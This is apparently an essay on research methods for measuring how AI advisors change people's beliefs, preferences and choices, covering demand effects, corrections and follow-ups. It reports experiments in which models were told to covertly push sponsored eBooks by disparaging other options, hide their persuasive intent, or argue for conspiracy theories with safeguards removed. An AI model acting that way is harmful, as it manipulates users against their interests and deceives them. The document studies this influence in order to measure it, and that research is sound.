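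Starting opinions can make a large difference to the measured effect even when everything else is similar. Chen, Kalla and Le wanted to compare their models with a campaign video opposing a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank. They used an earlier study in which the video had moved opinion by 9.7 points. After they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones in politics, age and other characteristics, the estimate fell to 5.9 points.

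The paper's two experiments also show why a larger measured effect for a newer model may not mean that it is more persuasive. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 argued for lower tuition fees with everyone, including people who already supported them, and raised support by 22.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same case only to opponents and raised support by 31.4 points. The older model had less room to show an effect because some of its participants were already supporters. Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, which gives a rough check on how much the change of participants mattered. Researchers who want to measure progress between models should test the old model again alongside the new one.

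## Telling better information from changed wants

Even an accurate measurement of the effect of advice doesn't show whether the advice changed what a person believes or what they want. Suppose a man wants a cheap, comfortable way to get to work and is considering an electric bicycle. An AI advisor tells him that his employer will pay part of the price, and he rates the bicycle higher. His wants are the same, but he has learned that the bicycle meets them better than he thought. If the advisor had instead convinced him to worry less about money, he might have given the same higher rating because his wants had changed.

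This distinction affects what can be done about bad advice. If the advisor was wrong about the employer, telling the person so should undo the change, but correcting the facts will not reverse it if he now cares less about money.

### An option as the sum of its attributes

The economist Kelvin Lancaster argued that people value products for their attributes, such as price and comfort. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) traces conjoint analysis to this idea. In conjoint analysis, researchers work out how much each attribute matters to people from how they rate or choose between whole products. In its simplest form, the model is

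value of an option = sum over attributes of (importance of the attribute × belief about how well the option does on it).

Suppose the man gives affordability and comfort an importance of 0.5 each. He scores the electric bicycle 4 out of 10 for affordability and 8 for comfort, and an ordinary bicycle 8 for affordability and 4 for comfort.

| | Electric bicycle | Ordinary bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 |
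| He learns that his employer will pay part of the price | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 |
| Price comes to matter less to him | 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 | 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 |

The electric bicycle's rating rises from 6 to 7 in both cases, so researchers can't tell from that rating alone which change took place. The ordinary bicycle's rating can help, because it falls only if price has come to matter less. Asking about options the advisor never mentioned can therefore help researchers distinguish the two changes.

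If both changes happen at once, the electric bicycle's rating rises to 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.5. There is no unique way to divide this increase of 1.5 points between the two changes, because the news about the employer adds 1 point if he still cares about price as much as before, but only 0.5 if he already cares less.

The model is also a simplification, since some people refuse to consider anything above a certain price, however comfortable it is. It also implies that praising an attribute someone doesn't care about has no effect, but *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that arguments about defence spending could backfire when they appealed to values the user didn't share.

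### Asking about beliefs and importance

The most direct design is to ask people, before and after the advice, how well each option does on each attribute and how much each attribute matters to them. If the man's affordability score rises from 4 to 6 and price matters as much to him as before, his answers suggest better information.

However, someone who has come to like the electric bicycle for another reason may rate everything about it more highly, including its price. He may also say that price matters less because he has already decided to buy it. In both cases, the changed preference caused the changed answers. Randomly assigning the advice doesn't solve this problem, because it shows that the advice changed both the attribute answers and the rating, but not which change caused the other.

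Questions that ask people how much they learned have the same problem. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between how much people said they had learned from an AI model and how much their attitudes changed. This fits with information having changed their minds, but people who changed their minds for other reasons may also say they learned a lot, because learning is a respectable reason to change one's mind.

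Conjoint analysis infers importance from how people rate invented options, instead of asking about it directly. Researchers could show the man two invented electric bicycles that are identical except for their prices, which he scores 4 and 8 for affordability. If price has an importance of 0.5, his ratings of the two bicycles should differ by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. If its importance falls to 0.25, the gap shrinks to 1 point. News that his employer will help pay for a particular real bicycle should leave the gap unchanged, because the descriptions state the prices. The method can still go wrong if he assumes that the more expensive bicycle is better made, or if the advisor changed his idea of what a reasonable price is.

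Researchers can also vary how the advisor argues. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested several versions of an AI model that argues people out of conspiracy beliefs. The model still reduced these beliefs when it disclosed its persuasive goal, gave replies half as long, or sent a single tailored message with no conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. This is better evidence for the role of information than people's own reports, because the researchers controlled whether the model used facts. But the study measured beliefs rather than preferences, so the result may not apply to decisions about what to buy or how to live.

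### Options that are better on every count

Another design uses a pair of options in which one is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on some. In the model, the difference in value between them is the sum across attributes of importance × (better option's score − worse option's score). None of these terms can be negative, so the better option stays ahead however people weight the attributes. The index funds in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues worked this way because one fund always left the participant with more money.

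If advice moves someone to the option that is worse on the listed features, a change in how much they value those features can't explain it. They must have misunderstood the options, failed to work out which was better, or valued something not listed, such as pleasing the advisor. If advice moves them to the better option, it probably helped them understand the choice.

This design can't measure changes in importance, because it removes their effect on the choice. A man who has stopped caring about price will still choose the fund that leaves him with more money. Most decisions people take to an AI advisor involve a trade-off, so the results may be weak evidence of how advice affects those decisions.

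### Assigning preferences and paying for them

Researchers can also tell people what to want and pay them for choosing it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three attributes, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target might be told to like safety, dislike speed and be indifferent to trust. Targets got $1 each time they chose the proposal that best fit their assigned values.

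The persuader knew all nine effects of the proposals, while the target did not know four of them. The researchers designed the game so that the target would at first favour proposal C. Learning two particular facts would make the persuader's proposal, A, look best to the target, but with all the facts the target would choose B. A persuader could therefore win by telling the truth selectively, without changing what the target wanted. Better information about some attributes can lead a person away from the option that would serve them best.

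OpenAI's model o3 persuaded 58% of human targets, compared with 35% for human persuaders. The researchers calculated that a "rational bot" with the same values and information as the targets would have chosen o3's proposal 49 percentage points less often than they did.

In another experiment, targets used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. Here o3 persuaded 66% of people but would have persuaded the bot only 12% of the time. Moore and colleagues suggest that the persuaders were probably changing how much weight people gave to the attributes.

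Changed wants can't easily explain most of the 54-point gap, because the gap was already 49 points in the experiment where the researchers assigned the values. One explanation for both gaps is how people handled ties. If two proposals looked equally good, the bot always kept its first favourite, while people could go along with the persuader without ending up worse off. With assigned values, people and the bot made the same choice in 61% of games, and where they differed, the person's choice was never worse on those values.

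Assigning values also works only if people follow them. Of 366 completed games with assigned values, the researchers excluded 182 because the target's first choice, made before any persuasion, didn't fit the values on the screen. With people's own values, they excluded 224 of 370. Some of these people may have cared about one attribute much more than another, a difference the researchers lost when they reduced the survey answers to like, dislike or indifferent.

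When people do follow assigned values, the experiment can show how advice changes their understanding of the options. It can't show whether the advice would have changed their own wants. Sabour and colleagues' trial has the same limitation, because its participants chose for invented users.

### Correcting the facts and asking again

If an advisor has given someone false information, researchers can correct it and ask for a new rating. Suppose the advisor invented the employer's contribution and also convinced the man that price matters less, which raised his rating from 6 to 7.5. Once he learns that there is no contribution, his rating in the model falls to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7. The half-point drop comes from correcting the belief, and the remaining 1-point increase over his first rating comes from the change in how much price matters to him.

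Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used this procedure for beliefs in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model. The first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and an AI model rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level.

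The researchers conclude that the correction more than undid the effect. This is true of the rating, but the correction was also a persuasive conversation and may have lowered belief for reasons unrelated to the earlier false claims. Other participants talked only to a model that argued against their theory, and their belief fell by 12.1 points. If the correction alone would have had the same effect, people who had first been misled still believed the theory 6.3 points more than they would have without the false claims (12.1 − 5.8). Researchers could measure this directly by giving the correction to a random group that never heard the false claims.

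A correction can also make its subject seem more important, which further complicates measuring preferences. In *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) showed 2,480 French voters misleading claims about refugees by the far-right presidential candidate Marine Le Pen, official facts, or both. Fact-checking improved voters' knowledge but did not affect their policy conclusions or their support for her. Even the facts alone did not reduce her support. The researchers found evidence that this was partly because any mention of immigration drew attention to the issue.

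If a person's rating stays high after a correction, the original advice or the correction itself may have changed what they care about, or they may not believe the correction. Asking them about the corrected fact can rule out disbelief, and a group that receives only the correction helps to separate the other two explanations.

### A conversation that shifted value priorities

An AI model might change what matters to people without recommending anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas, wrote advice for the person facing each one, and answered a values questionnaire after each piece of advice. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner preferred to stay.

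For the second dilemma, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a fixed text written by AI. They told the models to help participants think without recommending an action or advocating any values. The fixed text restated considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The questionnaire describes people with various values and asks participants how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each participant's average answer from that participant's scores to measure which values mattered more to them than others. Their main measure was the importance of personal interests, such as achievement and independence, minus the importance of social ones, such as caring for others and tradition.

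Compared with the fixed text, the conversations shifted priorities towards personal interests by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from a higher priority on achievement and power. Concern for others hardly fell in the uncorrected answers.

By the next dilemma, the other groups differed from the fixed-text group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points. The effect had mostly faded, but some of it may have remained, because the margin of error is about 0.26 points either way. About a third of the narrowing happened because the fixed-text group kept moving towards personal interests, not because the others moved back. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports longer-lasting effects from a chatbot set up to persuade.

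The cause of the temporary shift is uncertain. People who chatted had more time to think, since they spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second dilemma and those who read the text spent 9. The models could also raise new considerations, unlike the text. The researchers didn't score which action people recommended, so it is unknown whether the shift affected their advice. Still, the study suggests that even a neutral advisor may change how much weight people give to an option's attributes. Participants' opinions of the AI didn't predict whose priorities changed.

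### Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

Knowing whether advice changed beliefs or wants doesn't settle whether the influence was acceptable. An advisor can change beliefs by lying, and a friend can change what someone cares about by giving good reasons. *DeliberationBench* instead proposes testing whether AI models change people's views in the same way as organised public deliberation.

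In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, randomly sampled citizens give their opinions on some policies. They then read balanced materials, discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts and give their opinions again. *DeliberationBench* uses four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots.

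In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated some of these proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking to one of six AI models. The models had no instruction to persuade. Three-quarters of participants, chosen at random, discussed the proposals' topic, and the rest chatted about travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations about their topic (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and p = 0.01 for those about chatbots). The travel chats showed no clear sign of this pattern.

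The argument for using deliberation as a standard is that people can agree on a fair process without first agreeing on which policies are right. Participants in the polls learn more about the subject, hear from people who disagree with them, and change their minds mainly for reasons they accept. If AI conversations move opinion in the same direction, that is some evidence that people are responding to similar reasons.

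However, very different conversations can produce the same average change, just as two different changes produced the same rating in the bicycle example. A model could raise support for a carbon tax by inventing statistics, and it would score well on this measure if deliberation had also raised support. The authors acknowledge that a similar result doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

The correlation also does not measure the size of the effect. If a poll moved opinion on three proposals by +0.2, +0.4 and −0.1 points and a chatbot moved it by +2, +4 and −1, the correlation would be perfect, even though the chatbot moved opinion ten times as far. A correlation over 65 proposals would also not reliably reveal that a company had biased its model on just one of them.

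Other results suggest the conversations differed from deliberation. The spread of opinions narrowed by 0.13 points in the polls but widened by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The difference from the travel group could be due to chance, though (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not clearly change after the AI conversations. The authors suggest sycophancy may be responsible, but they didn't test this.

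Deliberation is an imperfect standard as well. Someone has to choose the materials and experts, and if they leave out a relevant fact, an AI model that supplies it might improve on the poll but score worse. The comparison is more useful for finding influence that needs investigation than for approving it. A stronger case for approval would also need evidence that the model's claims were true, that its arguments were balanced, and that people still accepted their new views after hearing what the model had left out.

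### Whether a neutral record exists

All these designs compare a person's preference after the advice with another record of that person's preference. Ideally, one such record would show what the person really wants, free of anyone's influence.

One view is that people have stable preferences, at least approximately. Rahman and colleagues cite research finding that people's broad ranking of values usually changes only over years, while the values on their minds at a given moment depend on the situation. They compare the shift in their study to a compass needle that a nearby magnet temporarily deflects. On this view, researchers should measure preferences before the conversation, without the AI's help, or some time afterwards. If someone gives price the same weight on three different days and in two formats, and changes that weight only just after talking to an advisor, there is good reason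 to treat the steady answer as their own.

The opposing view is that people partly form their preferences in conversation. People often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, even the fixed-text group's priorities drifted. Long-standing values also come partly from years of talking to parents, friends and teachers. If the man had never thought about how much comfort matters on a daily commute, his answer before the conversation may be less considered than his answer after it, and no more authentic.

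*DeliberationBench* gives special weight to what people think after a well-organised discussion, while the compass comparison treats the answer from outside the conversation as the truer one. Both approaches can be reasonable. An earlier answer is a better guide when the person had already thought about the decision, and a later one is better when the discussion supplied facts or reasons the person would want to consider.

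How long a preference lasts also doesn't show whether advice gave someone better information or changed what they want. Rahman and colleagues note that the values on a person's mind during a decision predict their choice especially well. If the man buys the electric bicycle while price seems unimportant, he still has to pay for it when his usual priorities return.

Researchers can measure the effect of advice by comparing randomly assigned groups. They need a neutral record of people's preferences only if they also claim that an advisor led people away from what they really wanted. In that case, they should say which record they used and why it should count more than the others. They should also check whether the conclusion changes with a different record, such as the answers people give after a balanced discussion.

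## Checking that the change is real and lasts

Someone who rates an option higher after talking to an AI advisor may now like it more, or may be giving the answer they think the researchers want. Even if the change is real, the old preference may return within a month. To check, researchers can test how much people's answers shift when they are given hints about what the researchers want, offer choices with real consequences, and ask the same people again later.

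### When participants can guess what researchers expect

Suppose 400 homeowners need new heating. A random half talk to an AI advisor that promotes a heat pump, and the other half chat with an AI model about gardening. Afterwards, the advised group rates the heat pump 6.8 out of 10 on average and the control group rates it 6.0, an apparent effect of 0.8 points. If 40% of the advised people guessed that the researchers hoped the advice would work, and added a point to their rating to be helpful, that would account for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points, or half of the measured effect.

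Random assignment doesn't remove this demand effect. It makes both groups equally willing, on average, to please the researchers, but only the advised group can tell which answer would please them. Ten minutes of praise for heat pumps makes the trial's purpose fairly obvious, while a chat about gardening gives no clue.

Choosing at random which option the advisor promotes doesn't separate persuasion from politeness. Participants may add a point to their rating of whichever option it promotes, such as a heat pump or a gas boiler, just to be polite. Comparing the advisor with a neutral one has the same weakness, because the neutral advisor promotes no option for people to favour. Participants who resent being pushed may instead lower their rating, which makes the advice look weaker than it was.

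### Telling participants the hypothesis

If people want to please researchers but don't know how, telling them what the researchers expect should make the measured effect larger. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested this by repeating five kinds of political science experiment with over 12,000 participants and telling a random group of them what the researchers hoped to find. The experiments were short. In one, participants judged a job applicant whose name suggested his race, and in another they read about a welfare recipient who had been unlucky.

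Mummolo and Peterson found that telling participants what the researchers expected did not change the results. Even paying participants to respond that way did not consistently produce a demand effect.

This is good news for short survey experiments, but it may not apply to long conversations with an AI. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses a less comforting explanation from a researcher named Sood, that participants were too inattentive to act on the information. Someone who spends ten minutes replying to an AI advisor is probably paying more attention than someone who skims a paragraph.

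The test can also miss a demand effect, because telling people the hypothesis can only increase the effect if they haven't already worked it out. When an advisor openly promotes heat pumps, most people may know what the researchers are looking for. Telling them would then change nothing, even if many of them had added a point to be polite.

Telling part of the control group that the researchers expect high ratings would be more informative. If these people, who only chatted about gardening, rate the heat pump 0.4 points higher than the rest of the control group, demand effects of that size are plausible in the advised group too.

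### Using hints to set limits on the effect

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposed using deliberate hints to calculate how large a demand effect could be. In the heating trial, some randomly chosen people in each group could be told that the researchers expect high ratings for the heat pump, and others that the researchers expect low ones. Here are invented average ratings.

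| Hint | Advised group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers expect high ratings | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Researchers expect low ratings | 6.6 | 5.9 |

If the hints are strong enough, the average honest rating in each group lies between its two hinted averages. The smallest possible advice effect is then 6.6 − 6.2 = 0.4 points, and the largest is 7.0 − 5.9 = 1.1 points. Because the smallest possible effect is above zero, the advice had some effect in this example, ignoring sampling error.

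De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 classic tasks from experimental economics, with around 19,000 participants. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they take as a sign that typical demand effects are modest. In a trial where ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is about a quarter of a point. Sensitivity to hints varied with the task, how attentive people were, and whether the stakes were real or hypothetical.

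The method works only if the deliberate hint outweighs the clues people get from the treatment itself. A one-sentence hint that researchers expect low ratings may not outweigh ten minutes of arguments for a heat pump. If advised people still inflate their ratings after reading it, the lower limit of 0.4 is too high. Researchers could use a stronger hint, such as a direct request to give low ratings, but this produces a wider range.

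*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. For AI advice, one such design is to ask again in a survey that looks unrelated. Some days after the conversation, the same people receive an invitation with a different title and layout, and the heat pump appears among questions about insulation, cars and holidays. Participants have little reason to connect the two surveys, and so little reason to give the answers they think the researchers want.

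If the effect is smaller in the disguised survey, people may have been polite the first time, or they may have forgotten the arguments since. To tell which, researchers can randomly assign half the participants to the disguised survey and the other half to an openly labelled follow-up on the same day. Both groups have had the same time to forget, so any difference in the effect of the advice comes from the disguise. Participants should agree at the start to receive further surveys, and researchers should explain afterwards how the surveys were connected.

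### Comparing persuaders with the same goal

Researchers can also compare two advisors whose goals are equally obvious. If people raise their ratings merely because they noticed the goal, they should raise them equally for both advisors.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, allows many comparisons of this kind. In three experiments with 76,977 UK participants, 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with the control groups, the models shifted average agreement by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

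A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more than the message did. Models told to give plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. All these participants were given one-sided arguments for a position, so noticing the goal can't easily explain the differences.

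In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders who argued for the same positions. Participants were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. Control participants talked to an AI model about a neutral topic. Relative to this control group, the AI persuaders moved opinion by about 13 points, ordinary online participants acting as persuaders moved it by 4.7, and elite competitive debaters moved it by 8.3. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, they moved it by 9.7 points.

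The researchers then made the AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. This version was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. Both versions of the AI had the same goal, so a demand effect that depends only on knowing the goal can't explain the 4.2-point difference. However, a longer stream of arguments might make people feel more obliged to agree, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out demand effects.

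### Choosing a book to keep

A participant can easily give a higher rating just to be polite, because the rating has no consequences for her. She has more reason to answer honestly if she will receive the option she chooses, which economists call an incentivised choice.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five AI models. The researchers had made a fifth of the books "sponsored" but didn't tell most participants.

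Each time a model searched the catalogue, it got the five books that best matched the request, and a computer randomly chose one of the five to be sponsored. A reader who loves crime novels might see five of them, but her taste can't affect which one the model promotes. If promotion has no effect, about 20% of people will choose a sponsored book, however strong their prior preferences are.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
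|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide its intention | 40.7% |

The most useful comparison is between 61.2% and 26.8%, because both groups talked to a chatbot that showed the sponsored books first. The instruction to persuade therefore changed the choices of at least 34 in every 100 people. The gap between the persuasion group and the search page group is 39 points, but this also includes the effect of using a chatbot.

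Demand effects are unlikely to explain this result, since people can't choose a sponsored book to please researchers if they don't know which books are sponsored. Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Even if all of them had chosen a sponsored book to please the researchers, which is very unlikely, the persuasion effect would still be about 12 points.

The models often promoted the sponsored book by making the others sound worse. They added more warnings to their descriptions of the other books, and described the sponsored one in 67 more words on average. People chose the sponsored book more often when the model did more to discourage them from choosing the others, although the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random. This kind of influence is another reason to ask people to rate every option.

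### What labels and hidden intentions changed

The labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but they may still have had an effect. The estimated reduction was 5.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. The researchers also didn't randomly assign participants to see labels. They tested the version without labels in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with different participants, so differences between the two samples could have hidden part of the effect or exaggerated it.

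The researchers also asked which books the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average was 17.9% with the persuasive chatbot, 35.1% with labels, and 9.5% when the chatbot hid its attempts to persuade. The score with labels looks surprisingly low, since the labels had shown which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Anyone who didn't consider an openly labelled advertisement biased would also have scored zero.

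Hiding the intention made the chatbot less persuasive, probably because it had to promote the sponsored books less forcefully. A company that wants to avoid detection may therefore have to accept a smaller effect.

### Whether people wanted the books

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots had created genuine interest, because people who had picked a book just to comply would have been more likely to exchange it for money.

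This is some evidence of a real change in preference, but each group had only about 400 people, so the trial could have missed a difference of several points. About two-thirds of participants also preferred $1 to a book that typically cost around $7, so the trial shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice people don't care much about. A choice of pension or career could be harder to change.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, 3.2 in the group whose chatbot described books neutrally, and 1.2 in the search group. Most people in the persuasion groups who had kept their book the first time still wanted it. But the disclosure may have created a demand effect, because people had just learned that the researchers considered the chatbot manipulative.

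No participant received an eBook. After collecting the data, the researchers discovered a logistical problem and instead paid participants the price of the book they had chosen. This doesn't weaken the results, because when participants made their choice, they believed they would get the book.

### Persuading people to donate

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI persuasion also affects what people do with money. Each of 2,888 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser, or an AI model that discussed a neutral topic. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

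Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The paper describes Claude as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain, because the fundraisers' true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is much more certain (11.3 to 18.1).

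That difference is also the best evidence against a demand effect. Participants who talked to Claude or a fundraiser knew that someone wanted them to donate, and may have given up a few pence to be polite. If politeness affected both groups equally, it cancels out when researchers compare them.

The researchers also report that, among people who donated, those who talked to Claude gave 12.9 pence more than those who talked to a fundraiser. This comparison is less reliable because Claude also persuaded more people to donate, so the donors in the two groups may be different kinds of people. Averaging over everyone, including people who gave nothing, avoids this problem.

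By contrast, Maier and colleagues found no clear effect of ordinary AI advice on donations. Average donations in their experiment were slightly lower with AI advice, whereas an increase of 21% of the money available would have been about £20, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. The advisors' goals are a more likely explanation. The AI in their experiment had no donation to promote and usually went along with people's plans, while Claude had instructions to raise donations using concrete facts about what each donation would achieve.

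The stakes could also matter, since giving up some of £1 is easier than giving up some of a possible £97. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a neutral advisor or a persuader and asking both groups about the same sum.

A trial that aims to predict behaviour should measure behaviour, because a change in ratings does not reliably predict a change in what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier research on political action, in which a conversation's effect on attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. Conversations full of information worked well for changing attitudes but less well for prompting political action.

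### Following people up

To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers need to ask the control group again as well. Suppose that a month after the heating trial, the government announces a subsidy for heat pumps.

| | Advised | Control | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Two months later | 6.8 | 6.5 | 0.3 |

The advice effect has shrunk by more than half, but the advised group likes heat pumps as much as before. The control group has learned from the news what the advisor told the advised group. If researchers had followed up only the advised group, they would have concluded that the whole effect had lasted. If the news had instead raised both groups' ratings equally, the advice effect would have stayed the same.

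Advice also prompts people to read and talk about a subject. If it makes someone curious enough to visit a neighbour with a heat pump, what they learn there is part of its effect. Researchers can ask what people have read or discussed since the conversation, but they shouldn't adjust for the answers, because this could remove part of the effect they want to measure.

Some participants won't return for the follow-up, and those who found the advice convincing may be more willing to. If researchers compare everyone's first result with the later result of those who returned, they can't tell whether the effect faded or the mix of people changed. It is better to calculate both the initial and later effects using only the people who returned, though researchers still have to check whether similar kinds of people returned from each group.

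A follow-up also needs more participants than the original trial, because the effect has usually shrunk by then. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so if 40% of the effect remains, researchers need 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many people. In the earlier sample-size example, 129 people per group were enough to detect half a point. Detecting the remaining 0.2 points would take about 800 per group, so researchers would have to recruit about 1,150 per group if 30% don't come back. The real number is probably higher, since answers given months apart are less closely correlated.

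### What remained after one month and after ten

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* includes a follow-up one month after its first experiment. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o and answered both times, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. An immediate effect of 9 points, for example, would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points. The follow-up covers only GPT-4o, so it can't show whether the most persuasive of the 19 models also had the most lasting effects.

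Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original sample, answered between five and ten months after first taking part.

| | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

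Both columns describe the same people. Participants who had talked to an AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers accounted for differences in who came back. The 1.9-point effect is less certain because it is close enough to zero that a small difference between returning AI and control participants could matter.

The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but not about the other 11. Those 11 points may have been a real change of opinion that faded, or partly a demand effect that disappeared when the conversation ended. A disguised survey a day or two after the conversation would have helped distinguish these explanations.

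About 40% of the effect remained after one month in one study, and about 15% remained after ten months in the other. But the studies used different models and issues, so the difference may not be due to time. To measure how an effect fades, researchers could randomly assign each participant a follow-up date, such as one week, one month or six months later. Asking each person only once also avoids reminding people of the conversation.

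Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much of it the participants gave. But the charity keeps the first donation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades. For a decision people make once, such as buying a heat pump, the advice only has to work until they sign the contract. A lasting effect matters more for decisions they make repeatedly, such as what to eat or whom to vote for.

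### When people say they followed the advice

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who got personal advice from GPT-4o said two to three weeks later that they had followed it. Some of them would have done the same things anyway, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the advice. The control group can't be used to estimate how many would have done so, because it talked about hobbies instead.

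People also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and they may have misremembered or said yes because it seemed the better answer. Those who had found the advice surprising were more likely to report following it, which suggests that they weren't all doing what they had already planned. But the researchers didn't randomise how surprising the advice was, so the link may arise because people who enjoy new ideas both notice surprising advice and act on it.

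A small change to the design could have measured the effect on behaviour. Before the random assignment, everyone, including the people who would later discuss hobbies, chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. An AI model could have used those answers to write each person a list of recommended steps, and the researchers could have shown the lists to only a random half of the people. At the follow-up, they could have asked everyone which steps on their list they had taken. The difference in steps taken between the halves would be the effect of receiving the advice.

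The trial does give a valid comparison of well-being, because every group answered the same questions before the conversation, straight after it, and at the follow-up. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between groups. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, sleep and anxiety into one score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed hobbies, relative to their starting scores. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

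Personal advice brought no clear lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. The trial doesn't show whether the advice was better than no conversation, because everyone talked to a chatbot. The early difference may have arisen because talking about hobbies cheered people up, or because thinking about a problem upset them.

The hobby control group also helps show whether the advice caused harm. By the follow-up, about 6–8% of people in each group had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. Without the control group, readers might have blamed the advice for this.

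People who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 more on the same score than people who hadn't. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because the difference between followers and non-followers was even larger in the hobby group, at 0.17. Motivated people may both act on suggestions and feel better for other reasons. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest a demand effect, in which people report following the advice and feeling better because they think the study expects both.

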